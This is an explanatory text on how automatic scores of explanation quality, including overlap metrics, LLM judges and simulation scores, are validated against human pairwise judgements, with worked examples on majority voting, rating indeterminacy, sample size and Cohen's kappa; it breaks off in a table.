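# Validating automatic scores of explanation quality against human judgement

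## Automatic scores for explanations and how they are checked

An explanation-quality metric automatically scores a written explanation or picks the better of two. Researchers who work on explaining language models use these metrics because asking people is slow and expensive. For that reason, researchers often have people rate only a small subset of the explanations they generate, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They use the metric for the rest. The metric is a proxy, meaning that researchers measure it because the quantity they care about is harder to measure. To justify using it, they collect human judgements on a sample and report how often the metric agrees.

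Many papers on text generation omit even this check. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a text-generating system. Of these, 98 used automatic metrics and 59 used human evaluation, but only a small minority related the two sets of results.

### Two kinds of explanation

Some explanations give a model's reasons for an answer. Suppose that a fact-checking model receives the claim "The museum is open on Monday" together with one line of evidence, "Opening hours: Tuesday to Sunday", and answers that the claim is false. Two candidate explanations of that answer might run:

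- **A:** "Monday is missing from the listed opening days."
- **B:** "The museum is closed on Monday, as most museums are."

Sun calls such free-text reasons natural language explanations, which may contain information from outside the input, as B does. A model can write its reasons before, after, or jointly with its answer. When the answer comes first, the procedure doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe what led to the answer.

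Other explanations describe what an internal unit of a model responds to. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each unit has an activation value at each token. The unit may be a single neuron or a "feature" extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, few of which are active at once. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Anyone with access to the model can compare that explanation with recorded activations. The museum explanations have no such record to compare with, so metrics for the two kinds of text have developed differently.

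### What the metrics compute

**Overlap with a reference text.** The oldest metrics in use compare an explanation with one that a person has written. *ROUGE* (2004), a package for scoring automatic summaries, counts the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words), word sequences and word pairs that a text shares with a human-written reference. For example, if the reference is "The museum opens Tuesday to Sunday, so it is closed on Monday", explanation A contains three of its twelve words and explanation B contains six. The simplest ROUGE score, the share of reference words recovered, is then 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, instead measures the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference, usually for runs of one to four words, and penalises candidates that are too short. On single words alone, A would get 3/8 and B 6/10. B scores higher on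 both metrics, although only A refers to the evidence.

**Learned similarity.** BERTScore compares vectors instead of matching exact words. A language model turns each token of both texts into a context-dependent vector, and the metric pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Averaging those similarities over the reference tokens gives recall, averaging them over the candidate tokens gives precision, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. "Listed opening days" in A can therefore earn credit for being similar to "opens Tuesday to Sunday". The method still needs a reference, and an explanation that gives a different but equally good reason will tend to score poorly. Overlap metrics remain more common. Schmidtová and colleagues counted 95 uses of BLEU and 92 of ROUGE against 40 of BERTScore, despite earlier findings that BLEU and ROUGE correlate poorly with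 human judgement.

**An LLM judge** is a language model prompted to score or compare texts, often with a rubric that lists the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pairwise comparison, where the model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, from single-answer grading, where it scores one answer. Either method can include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of systems, while single grades may miss small differences. Because verdicts can also depend on which text comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

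*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed rubric for explanations as a sequence of yes-or-no checks. The evaluator first looks for an action and a reason, then checks six qualities such as cohesion and conciseness, then asks whether the text offers evidence and whether that evidence is plausible. The first failed check ends the evaluation. In the museum pair, the result would depend largely on the evidence, because A cites the listed hours, whereas B offers a generalisation about museums that the evaluator has to accept or reject. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues wanted a general-purpose rubric, so they deliberately left out criteria about a model's inner workings, such as fidelity. An explanation can therefore earn the top mark even if it misdescribes the model that produced it.

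**Simulation scores.** These test whether a model that has the explanation can predict behaviour. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure for neurons. One language model writes a description of a neuron from texts and activations. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a set of evaluation texts. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sets out the score as the Pearson correlation between true activations $a_t$ and predicted activations $\hat a_t$, pooled over all tokens $t$:

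$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

As an example of simulation scoring, suppose the evaluation texts are "don't stop now" and "the bus stop", each word is one token, and the feature is active only on the "stop" after "don't". A simulator given the correct description predicts activity on that token alone and reaches a correlation of 1. Given the looser description "the word *stop*", it predicts equal activity on both occurrences, and the correlation falls to about 0.63. Without "the bus stop" among the texts, the loose description would also score 1. EleutherAI makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that simulation scoring rewards descriptions that cover the activating cases but does too little to penalise those that also cover non-activating ones.

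Two variants take less compute, and in both a language model gives yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model reads the description and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model reads the description and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both are usually scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative items.

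### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

A good score on any of these metrics doesn't show which property of the explanation is good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. The definition of plausibility in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong. A third property, simulatability, is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's behaviour on other inputs.

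The museum pair shows how a more plausible explanation can be a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Most readers would probably find A more convincing, since it cites the evidence. If we changed the evidence to "Opening hours: Monday to Sunday" and ran the model again, a reader of A would expect it to accept the claim, but a reader of B might expect it to reject the claim as before, based on what museums usually do. If the model did reject it, we would learn that B was the better guide to its behaviour even though A was more plausible, which we could not have learned from reading A and B alone.

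Of the three properties, human preference directly measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) add that when an explanation looks odd, a person cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or has correctly exposed a flaw in the model. People can measure simulatability, but through a prediction task with right and wrong answers. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, annotators read a feature description and chose which of two texts would activate the feature.

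Sun points out that a model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so every automatic test of faithfulness is itself a proxy with its own assumptions, and different tests can lead to different conclusions. Simulation scores have a related limit. In its summary of the neuron work, OpenAI acknowledged that the descriptions capture a correlation without explaining the mechanism, so even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

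### The standard validation, step by step

Most validation studies follow roughly the same protocol. Suppose a team wants to validate an LLM judge for fact-checking explanations. It draws 200 claims from a dataset and obtains two explanations for each, usually from two different systems. Five raters then see the claim, the evidence, the model's answer and both explanations, without knowing which system wrote which. Each rater makes a pairwise judgement that A is better, B is better, or the two are tied.

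Suppose three raters choose A for the museum claim, one chooses B and one declares a tie. The majority vote, A, becomes the pair's single reference label. The pair is decisive because its label is a preference rather than a tie. If 40 of the 200 pairs end in a tie, analysts usually drop them and use the remaining 160. This choice can change the result considerably.

The team then computes the metric's margin for each pair, which is A's score minus B's. If the LLM judge grades the museum explanations 8 and 6, the margin is +2. A positive margin favours A, as the raters did, so the pair counts as a match. ROUGE's margin would be 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25, a mismatch. Only the sign matters at this stage, so a margin of +0.1 would also be a match. If the metric matches the raters on 120 of the 160 decisive pairs, raw agreement is 75%. Studies often also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement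 for the agreement expected by chance.

Published studies differ in how they compare automatic scores with human judgement. *RWGBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written related-work sections, used blinded raters and checked whether each metric favoured the same output as the unique human majority on decisive comparisons. Its LLM judge matched 11 of 17 decisive preferences about writing quality. With so few pairs, one changed verdict would move the result by about six percentage points. *ReFigBench* (2026), which covers reconstructing scientific figures as editable slides, used individual annotations instead of majorities. The sign of its judge's margin matched the human choice in 72.4% of 2,990 decisive annotations. This percentage excludes another 1,280 valid annotations, 30% of the total, that recorded no decisive preference.

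### From agreement to replacement

Researchers measure how well an automatic score agrees with people on one sample, then use the result to argue that the score can replace people elsewhere. For example, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. They concluded that an LLM judge was a promising alternative to human evaluation.

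The same step appears in work on explanations. For *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, three annotators repeated the judge's task on 30 features, predicting activations from descriptions. The judge, GPT-5-mini, matched them 97.3% of the time, which the paper presents as confirming the judge's "suitability as a proxy evaluator". The match shows only that the judge applies descriptions much as people do. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports similar figures but draws a narrower conclusion. Its automatic score for feature descriptions agreed with one annotator's pass-or-fail plausibility rating on 38 of 40 features and with the other's on 37. The paper claims only that the score agrees with human judgements of plausibility, which is the safer reading because the annotators rated plausibility.

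The wider inference holds only if the new texts resemble the sample and people judged the property that the metric's user needs. The score must also track that property itself, not something that happened to accompany it. If the better explanation in most of the 160 pairs were also the longer one, a metric that only counted words would show high agreement, and the user could not tell why from the agreement figure.

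Other kinds of evidence address these conditions more directly. In controlled tests, researchers change one property of an explanation at a time and record how the score changes, or they compare the metric with a scoring rule that doesn't use the explanation. Chen treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if it exceeds what the best such rule achieves on the same items, and if swapping in the wrong explanations removes that advantage. User studies test whether people who receive higher-scoring explanations predict the model's behaviour better or make better decisions. In selection tests, researchers pick the top-scoring explanations from many candidates and ask people to judge them afresh. These tests are relevant when developers use the metric to choose explanations or train on them, because the top-scoring explanations may be of a kind that was rare in the original sample.

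## Collecting human pairwise judgements and combining them

The way researchers collect and combine human judgements affects the reference labels, and therefore a metric's measured agreement with them. Researchers can show raters two explanations together and ask which is better, or show one at a time and ask for a score, say from 1 to 5. They then have to combine several people's answers into one reference label.

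### Pairs and ratings

A rater who scores explanations one at a time needs a stable idea of what a 3 or a 4 means, and people set these levels differently. Suppose a strict rater gives museum explanation A a 2 and B a 1, while a lenient rater gives them 5 and 4. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater had scored only A and the lenient rater only B, B would have won by 4 to 2. A pairwise question avoids this problem because each rater judges both texts by their own standard. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Thurstone's work of 1927. The method assumes that people are more reliable when they compare two items than when they evaluate each alone.

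However, a verdict that explanation A is better than B doesn't show whether both are good or both are useless, or whether A is slightly or vastly better. Verdicts on one claim's explanations also don't put them on a common scale with another claim's.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared ratings with pairwise comparisons, using the same experts and the same 150 Chinese paintings for both. The paintings covered three genres, with five experts for each genre. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and also compared pairs of paintings on each quality, with ties allowed. They used the rating scale very differently: average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 across experts, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Even so, their rankings were fairly similar, especially those from pairs. Kendall's W, which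 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly several people rank the same items, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings.

A ranking built from pairs draws on many more judgements than one built from single scores, so Zhao and colleagues also converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same pairs that the expert had compared directly. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons but on only 28.7% of the converted ones. The coarse scale may explain part of the gap, because giving two paintings a 3 produces a tie, even if the expert would have preferred one when seeing them side by side.

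For text, the gain from a simple choice seems smaller. Song and colleagues had three professional translators evaluate each machine translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. From English to German, alpha was 0.23 for single translations, 0.36 for side-by-side error marking and 0.24 for the simple choice. From Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. Seeing both translations raised agreement most when the translators also marked errors. Song and colleagues suggest that a simple choice adds to the mental load because raters must weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once. They estimate that a simple choice costs about a third less than marking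 errors in single translations, but it picks up fewer subtle differences.

Whether comparisons save time depends on how many pairs the study needs. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters were faster and more consistent when comparing than when scoring. But Zhao and colleagues' painting experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and only 7 on ratings. Fifty paintings form 1,225 possible pairs, and the study used 612 of them in each genre. In a metric validation with two explanations per claim, each claim adds only one pair, so 200 claims require 200 comparisons or 400 ratings.

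### What raters see and what they have to decide

Raters who know which system wrote a text may judge the system instead of the text. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, where 16 experts compared AI-written research reports. They removed model names and other identifying data, labelled the texts "Report 1" and "Report 2", and randomised the order for each pair. If a rater tends to favour the text on the left, random order stops that habit from consistently favouring one system. Even with names removed, a rater who has read many outputs may recognise a system by its style.

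The experts also had to read both reports in full before comparing them. Lv and colleagues encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and collected new judgements for any pair that an expert finished in under three minutes. They also warned the experts against rewarding length, heavy formatting or the number of citations, all of which an automatic score may reward too.

Raters can be asked to compare explanations on one quality or to give an overall preference. With an overall question, they decide for themselves how much each quality counts. Zhao and colleagues note that one expert may stress technique and another mood, so two people who see the same strengths in a painting may still give it different overall scores. In the museum pair, raters would choose A if asked which explanation makes better use of the evidence, and B if asked which gives more background. A rater who has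 to name an overall winner must decide which of these qualities matters more.

Lv and colleagues asked experts for an overall preference and told them, when qualities conflicted, to put fit with the query first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. This rule should make verdicts more consistent, but the labels then partly reflect the researchers' ranking of these qualities. If a metric is meant to measure one quality, asking about that quality gives a more relevant label. However, a question about faithfulness will still collect impressions of plausibility, because naming a quality doesn't let judges see it.

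Whether to use expert or lay raters depends partly on who will read the explanations. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) studied short explanations that an app might show its users. For each of 58 Spotify app reviews that expressed a need for explanation, professional requirements engineers wrote one explanation and ChatGPT generated another. Fourteen ordinary users, recruited through social networks, friends and family, chose between the two without knowing their origin.

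Lay raters suited the purpose, but they could not always check the content. The study's definition of "correctness" as a reason for a choice included perceived correctness when raters lacked the knowledge to judge accuracy. A metric that matches such votes may therefore measure how correct an explanation sounds.

Experts can check more, and researchers can train them. Lv and colleagues gave each expert 20 practice pairs and required them to match at least 80% of the labels the researchers had agreed on. This training removes misunderstandings about the task. It also selects people who judge as the researchers do, so high agreement among trained experts is weak evidence of how untrained readers would choose.

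**Forced choice or a tie option.** Lv and colleagues made each expert pick a winner and relied on the majority vote to handle the uncertainty. In their pilot studies, which allowed ties, the ties clustered on borderline pairs, and those pairs became the noisiest part of the data. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, argue instead that forcing raters to pick a winner creates noise when two texts barely differ. They had three experts sort answers to the same question into groups of equal quality.

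Each choice fits its study's purpose. Lv and colleagues wanted a preferred report in every pair to train a model, while Yang and colleagues wanted to know which texts people found equally good. Validating a metric usually requires both kinds of information, which is a reason to allow ties. But raters differ in how often they declare them. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Some ties therefore reflect a rater's habits more than the two items, so the instructions should state when a tie is appropriate.

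### From several votes to one label

The usual case for a majority vote is that individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose that one explanation in each pair really is better, that each rater identifies it with probability $p$, and that raters err independently. With an odd number of raters $n$ and no ties, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

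If three raters are each right with probability $p = 0.7$, independently of one another, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Five raters reach 83.7% and seven reach 87.4%, so each further pair of raters adds less.

The gain from majority voting depends on raters making independent errors. Suppose every rater always picks the longer explanation, and the longer one is worse in 30% of pairs. Each rater is then right 70% of the time, but they are all wrong on the same pairs, so a majority of any size is also right 70% of the time.

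Partly shared errors are probably more realistic. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse explanation is more fluent. Individual accuracy is again 70% overall. The table compares the three cases.

| Number of raters | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
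| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 70.0% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 80% | 70.0% |

When raters share some of their errors, adding raters makes the labels more accurate on most pairs but less accurate on the fifth of pairs where most raters are misled. On those pairs, a single rater is right 30% of the time, a majority of three 21.6% and a majority of five 16.3%. A metric that also favours fluent text would agree with these wrong labels, and a larger panel would make its agreement with human judgement look better.

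Reducing the votes to a label also discards how close they were. A 3:2 vote and a 5:0 vote both become "A is better", and a metric that favours B counts as one mismatch in either case. Yet a different panel could easily have reversed the 3:2 label. If 60% of all raters prefer A, a random panel of five will still produce a majority for B about 32% of the time. If opinion is evenly divided, five forced choices will still produce a label, and 62.5% of the time it will come from a 3:2 split.

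A close vote can have different causes. If five raters split three to two, they may all have found the explanations nearly equal and more or less guessed, or three may have cared strongly about evidence and two just as strongly about brevity. In the second case there may be no single right answer, and the label shows only which preference was more common on the panel. If a study publishes the individual votes, readers can tell close pairs from clear ones, but the votes alone don't show why a pair was close.

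### How much people disagree

Close votes are common when people judge explanations. In the study by Obaidi and colleagues, 31 of the 58 pairs of software explanations had no clear majority among the 14 users, and all 14 agreed on only three pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.16, where 0 is chance-level agreement among the raters and 1 is perfect agreement. Majority labels for most of these pairs would have been a very unstable target for a metric.

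In the same project, eight requirements engineers judged a different kind of text, formal statements of what the app must explain. They were unanimous on 28 of 58 pairs, with a kappa of 0.49. Their expertise may not explain this level of agreement, because the texts also differed and eight people reach unanimity more easily than fourteen.

Lv and colleagues used a much larger sample, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The label was unanimous for 57.8% of pairs and came from a 2:1 vote for the rest. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall and varied by topic, from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. Agreement also depends on which pairs the experts are given. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept only the two best reports for each query, which made the choices hard. The same experts would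 probably have agreed more often if each pair had contained one strong and one weak report.

Agreement between raters does not show that they are right. If we assume that errors are independent and all pairs are equally difficult, pairwise agreement equals $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is each rater's accuracy. An agreement of 71.4% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. But an accuracy of about 17% gives the same agreement. If an attractive feature misled raters that often on some pairs, their majority would be wrong about 92% of the time on those pairs. Identifying such pairs requires evidence other than the votes.

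### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A single rater may accept more than one verdict on the same pair. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and trace it to missing context or to a vague definition of the quality being judged. A rater of the museum pair might prefer A if "better" means better supported and B if it means more informative, but a forced choice records only one of these verdicts.

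As an alternative, Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every verdict that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. Suppose ten people judge the museum pair, and four accept only A, two accept only B, and four accept either. If the last four split evenly when forced to choose, the vote is 6:4 for A. A second panel, in which six people accept only A and four accept only B, would also vote 6:4. The response sets distinguish the two panels, because 80% accept A and 60% accept B in the first, compared with 60% and 40% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice data alone cannot recover the response sets unless the task instructions specify exactly what raters should do when several options seem right.

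The information lost by forcing a choice can lead a team to choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, and people accept both labels but choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one. Judge P also accepts both labels but picks "toxic" when forced, while judge Q accepts only "not toxic". Q therefore scores higher on forced-choice agreement. But a moderator who wants to remove everything that is toxic on some reasonable reading needs P, because Q would let the comment through.

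To measure how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues assembled 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They ran eight commercial language models as judges, ten times per item, with both forced-choice and response-set instructions. For each agreement measure, they picked the judge that scored best and tested it on two jobs: deciding which outputs to filter and estimating how many outputs have a given property. They then compared its performance with that of the best judge for each job.

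The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They used a parameter $\beta$, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They estimated $\beta$ for each LLM judge from its two sets of answers, and it varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. They then varied the human $\beta$ across the range found among the judges.

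Selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement often picked a poor one, and the losses grew as $\beta$ rose. In one toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of eight. The final NeurIPS version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports a maximum loss of 31%. Because the human response sets were simulated, these figures show how large the error can become under plausible assumptions. How often real raters would accept a second verdict is still unknown for each task.

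Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing ambiguity from the task where possible. For pairwise judgements, that means offering a precisely defined tie option. "Equally good" and "either could be better, depending on what you value" differ, so the instructions should specify whether a tie covers both. Where ambiguity remains, they recommend collecting response sets, which contain every option a rater accepts, and comparing the share of people who accept each option with the share of the judge's runs that accept it. Their measure sums the squared differences between these shares and averages over items. Response sets may require more thought from raters and so cost more.

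A team that already has forced-choice data can collect both kinds of answer on a small subset and use it to estimate how raters resolve their doubts. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete information. If even that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the full distribution of votes instead of the majority labels, and found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence often worked best:

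$$D(h \,\|\, j) = \sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{j_k}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ and $j_k$ is the share of the judge's runs that did so. Suppose people split 60:40 in favour of A. A judge that also splits 60:40 has a divergence of 0, while one that splits 95:5 has a divergence of about 0.56. Both judges favour A, so comparing majority labels would rate them equally.

### How many judgements a study needs

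The number of judgements depends on what the team wants to learn. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for one common question, whether people prefer one system's outputs to another's. Let $p$ now be the probability that a decisive judgement favours the second system, and let $\delta = |p - 0.5|$ be its distance from an even split. The required number of judgements is approximately

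$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

The constant 2.63 holds when $\alpha$, the accepted risk of a false alarm, is 5% and $\beta$, the accepted risk of missing a real preference, is 10%. If people have no preference, the observed share varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a preference when the observed share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For the observed share to pass that threshold 90% of the time, the true share must be about 1.28 standard deviations further from 50%. Setting $\delta$ equal to the total, $3.24/(2\sqrt{n})$, and solving for $n$ gives the rule. Because $\delta$ is squared, halving the preference margin quadruples the number of judgements needed.

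In Lee's worked example, a pilot of 50 judgements favours one system 56% of the time. This gives $\delta = 0.06$, so the study needs $n \approx 2.63/0.0036 \approx 731$ judgements. With a budget of 500, it could easily miss a preference of this size, so a null result would not show that the systems are equal. The pilot gives only a rough estimate of the preference, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 60%, 263 judgements would be enough, but at 53% the study would need about 2,900.

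The rule describes a best case because it leaves out ties and assumes independent judgements. If 30% of judgements are ties, a study needs about 1,044 judgements to obtain 731 decisive ones. The independence assumption held well in the public chatbot votes that Lee analysed, where few votes shared a prompt, but it rarely holds when a whole panel judges the same pairs. If $m$ people vote on each pair and their votes have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the overall preference rate is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent votes.

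This could change the conclusion about the software explanations. The 14 users cast 812 votes, 447 of them (55%) for the human-written explanations. Obaidi and colleagues treated all votes as independent and found this preference statistically significant (p = 0.004). If we take their kappa of 0.16 as a rough estimate of $\rho$, the factor is about 3.1, and the 812 votes carry about as much information as 260 independent ones. A 55% preference among 260 independent votes would not be significant at the 5% level.

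None of this determines how many pairs a team needs to validate a metric. People might prefer system A in 56% of pairs while the metric matches their verdicts on 90% of pairs, or on only half. For validation, the precision of the agreement estimate matters more. A raw agreement of 75% on 160 decisive pairs has a 95% interval of about 68% to 82%, and narrowing it to five points either side would take about 290 such pairs. A team that only wants to detect a preference between systems gains most by spreading its votes over as many pairs as possible, but a team validating a metric also has reason to collect several votes on each pair. The metric's verdict on each pair is judged against that pair's human label, so the label needs to be reliable.

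## Reading an agreement figure against chance and against human agreement

If a metric matches the human verdict on 75% of decisive pairs, it beats a coin flip, which would match about half of them, and a second person might do no better. Analysts therefore compare the figure with the agreement expected by chance and with the agreement people reach among themselves. Both comparisons involve choices that can make the same metric look worthless or excellent.

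### Agreement expected by chance

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to separate real agreement from coincidence. Suppose each pair shows one explanation on the left and one on the right. People prefer the left one in a share $\pi$ of pairs, and the metric prefers it in a share $\hat\pi$. If the metric's choices had nothing to do with people's, both would choose left in $\pi\hat\pi$ of pairs and both would choose right in $(1-\pi)(1-\hat\pi)$. The agreement expected by chance is the sum:

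$$p_e = \pi\hat\pi + (1-\pi)(1-\hat\pi).$$

With raw agreement $p_o$, the metric has gained $p_o - p_e$ over chance, and the most it could have gained is $1 - p_e$. Cohen's kappa is the ratio of the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through a table of 100 yes-or-no verdicts. Here are the same counts as choices between left and right:

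| | Metric prefers left | Metric prefers right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People prefer left** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **People prefer right** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The metric and people agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the metric achieves 40% of the possible improvement over chance.

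In this table kappa also equals 2 × 0.70 − 1, because people chose each side equally often. When $\pi = 0.5$, chance agreement is $0.5\hat\pi + 0.5(1-\hat\pi) = 0.5$ however often the metric chooses each side, so $\kappa = 2p_o - 1$. Raw agreement of 75% then always gives a kappa of 0.50, and 90% gives 0.80. Studies that randomise which explanation appears on which side have roughly balanced labels by design, so their kappa adds almost no information to raw agreement.

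Kappa adds more information to raw agreement when one verdict is rare. In another example from Rao and Callison-Burch, people mark 10 of 100 items as positive, and an LLM judge marks five of those 10 as positive and no others. Its raw agreement is 95% and its kappa is 0.64. A judge that marked every item negative would still reach 90% raw agreement, but its kappa would be 0. A judge that finds half the positives therefore looks only slightly better on raw agreement than one that finds none.

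### High agreement with a kappa near zero

The same correction can produce results that look absurd. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can identify when a remembered user preference should guide an answer. Two annotators judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 sampled situations. They agreed on 97.75% of them, yet kappa was −0.010.

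One annotator accepted 397 situations and rejected three, while the other accepted 394 and rejected six. They never judged the same request faulty. Two people who rejected that many situations at random would agree 97.77% of the time, slightly more than these two did. When asked whether the preference applied in each situation, the same annotators reached 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985. The situations came in contrasting pairs, so "applies" and "does not apply" were about equally common.

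Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. It supports the common criticism that kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Two raters who each label 95% of items correctly and err independently will agree on 90.5% of items, whatever the mix. But the same raters will have a kappa of 0.81 if half the items are positive and 0.25 if only 2% are.

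Kappa's defenders can reply that the lower value is informative. In the sample with 2% positives, each rater wrongly marks 5% of the negatives as positive. Because negatives are so much more common, only about 28% of a rater's positive labels are correct. This is a problem for anyone who needs to find the rare cases, and raw agreement does not show it.

In practice, kappa also becomes unstable when one verdict is rare. If the PairPref annotators had each made the same number of rejections but agreed on only one, kappa would have been 0.21. If the second annotator's six rejections had included all three of the first's, it would have been 0.66. Raw agreement would have been only 1.5 percentage points higher in the second case than in the first. With so few rejections, neither coefficient can establish how well the annotators recognise a faulty request. A better test would include more faulty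 requests.

Papers often translate kappa into words. Landis and Koch (1977) called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but described these divisions as arbitrary. On their scale, the two raters who are 95% accurate have "almost perfect" agreement in the balanced sample and "fair" agreement in the unbalanced one. The scale also uses the same words whatever the labels are for, though a kappa of 0.5 might be good enough to compare two systems over thousands of texts but too low to choose the explanation that one patient will read. Calderon, Reichart and Dror note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that traditional agreement measures have no universal threshold, and that a suitable one may vary across datasets and setups.

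### Kappa depends on what the labels name

For pairwise judgements, the analyst also has to decide whether the two labels name the system that wrote the preferred explanation or the side on which it appeared. The following derivation is original and uses invented figures.

Suppose every pair contains one explanation from system X and one from system Y, and people prefer X's in 90% of pairs. A metric that picks X at random in 90% of pairs is useless, but it agrees with people on X in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and on Y in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so raw agreement is 82%.

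If the labels are "X" and "Y", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the study instead placed the explanations on random sides and the labels are "left" and "right", the metric and the people still agree on the same 82% of pairs, but each side now wins half the time. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64, which counts as "substantial" agreement.

The two kappas define chance differently. With side labels, the baseline is guessing without knowing which system wrote which text, so a metric can raise its kappa by picking the system that usually wins. With system labels, the baseline picks X as often as the metric does, so the metric can raise its kappa only by identifying the pairs where the usual winner loses. The table adds two other scoring rules.

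| Scoring rule | Raw agreement | Kappa, system labels | Kappa, side labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks X at random in 90% of pairs | 82% | 0 | 0.64 |
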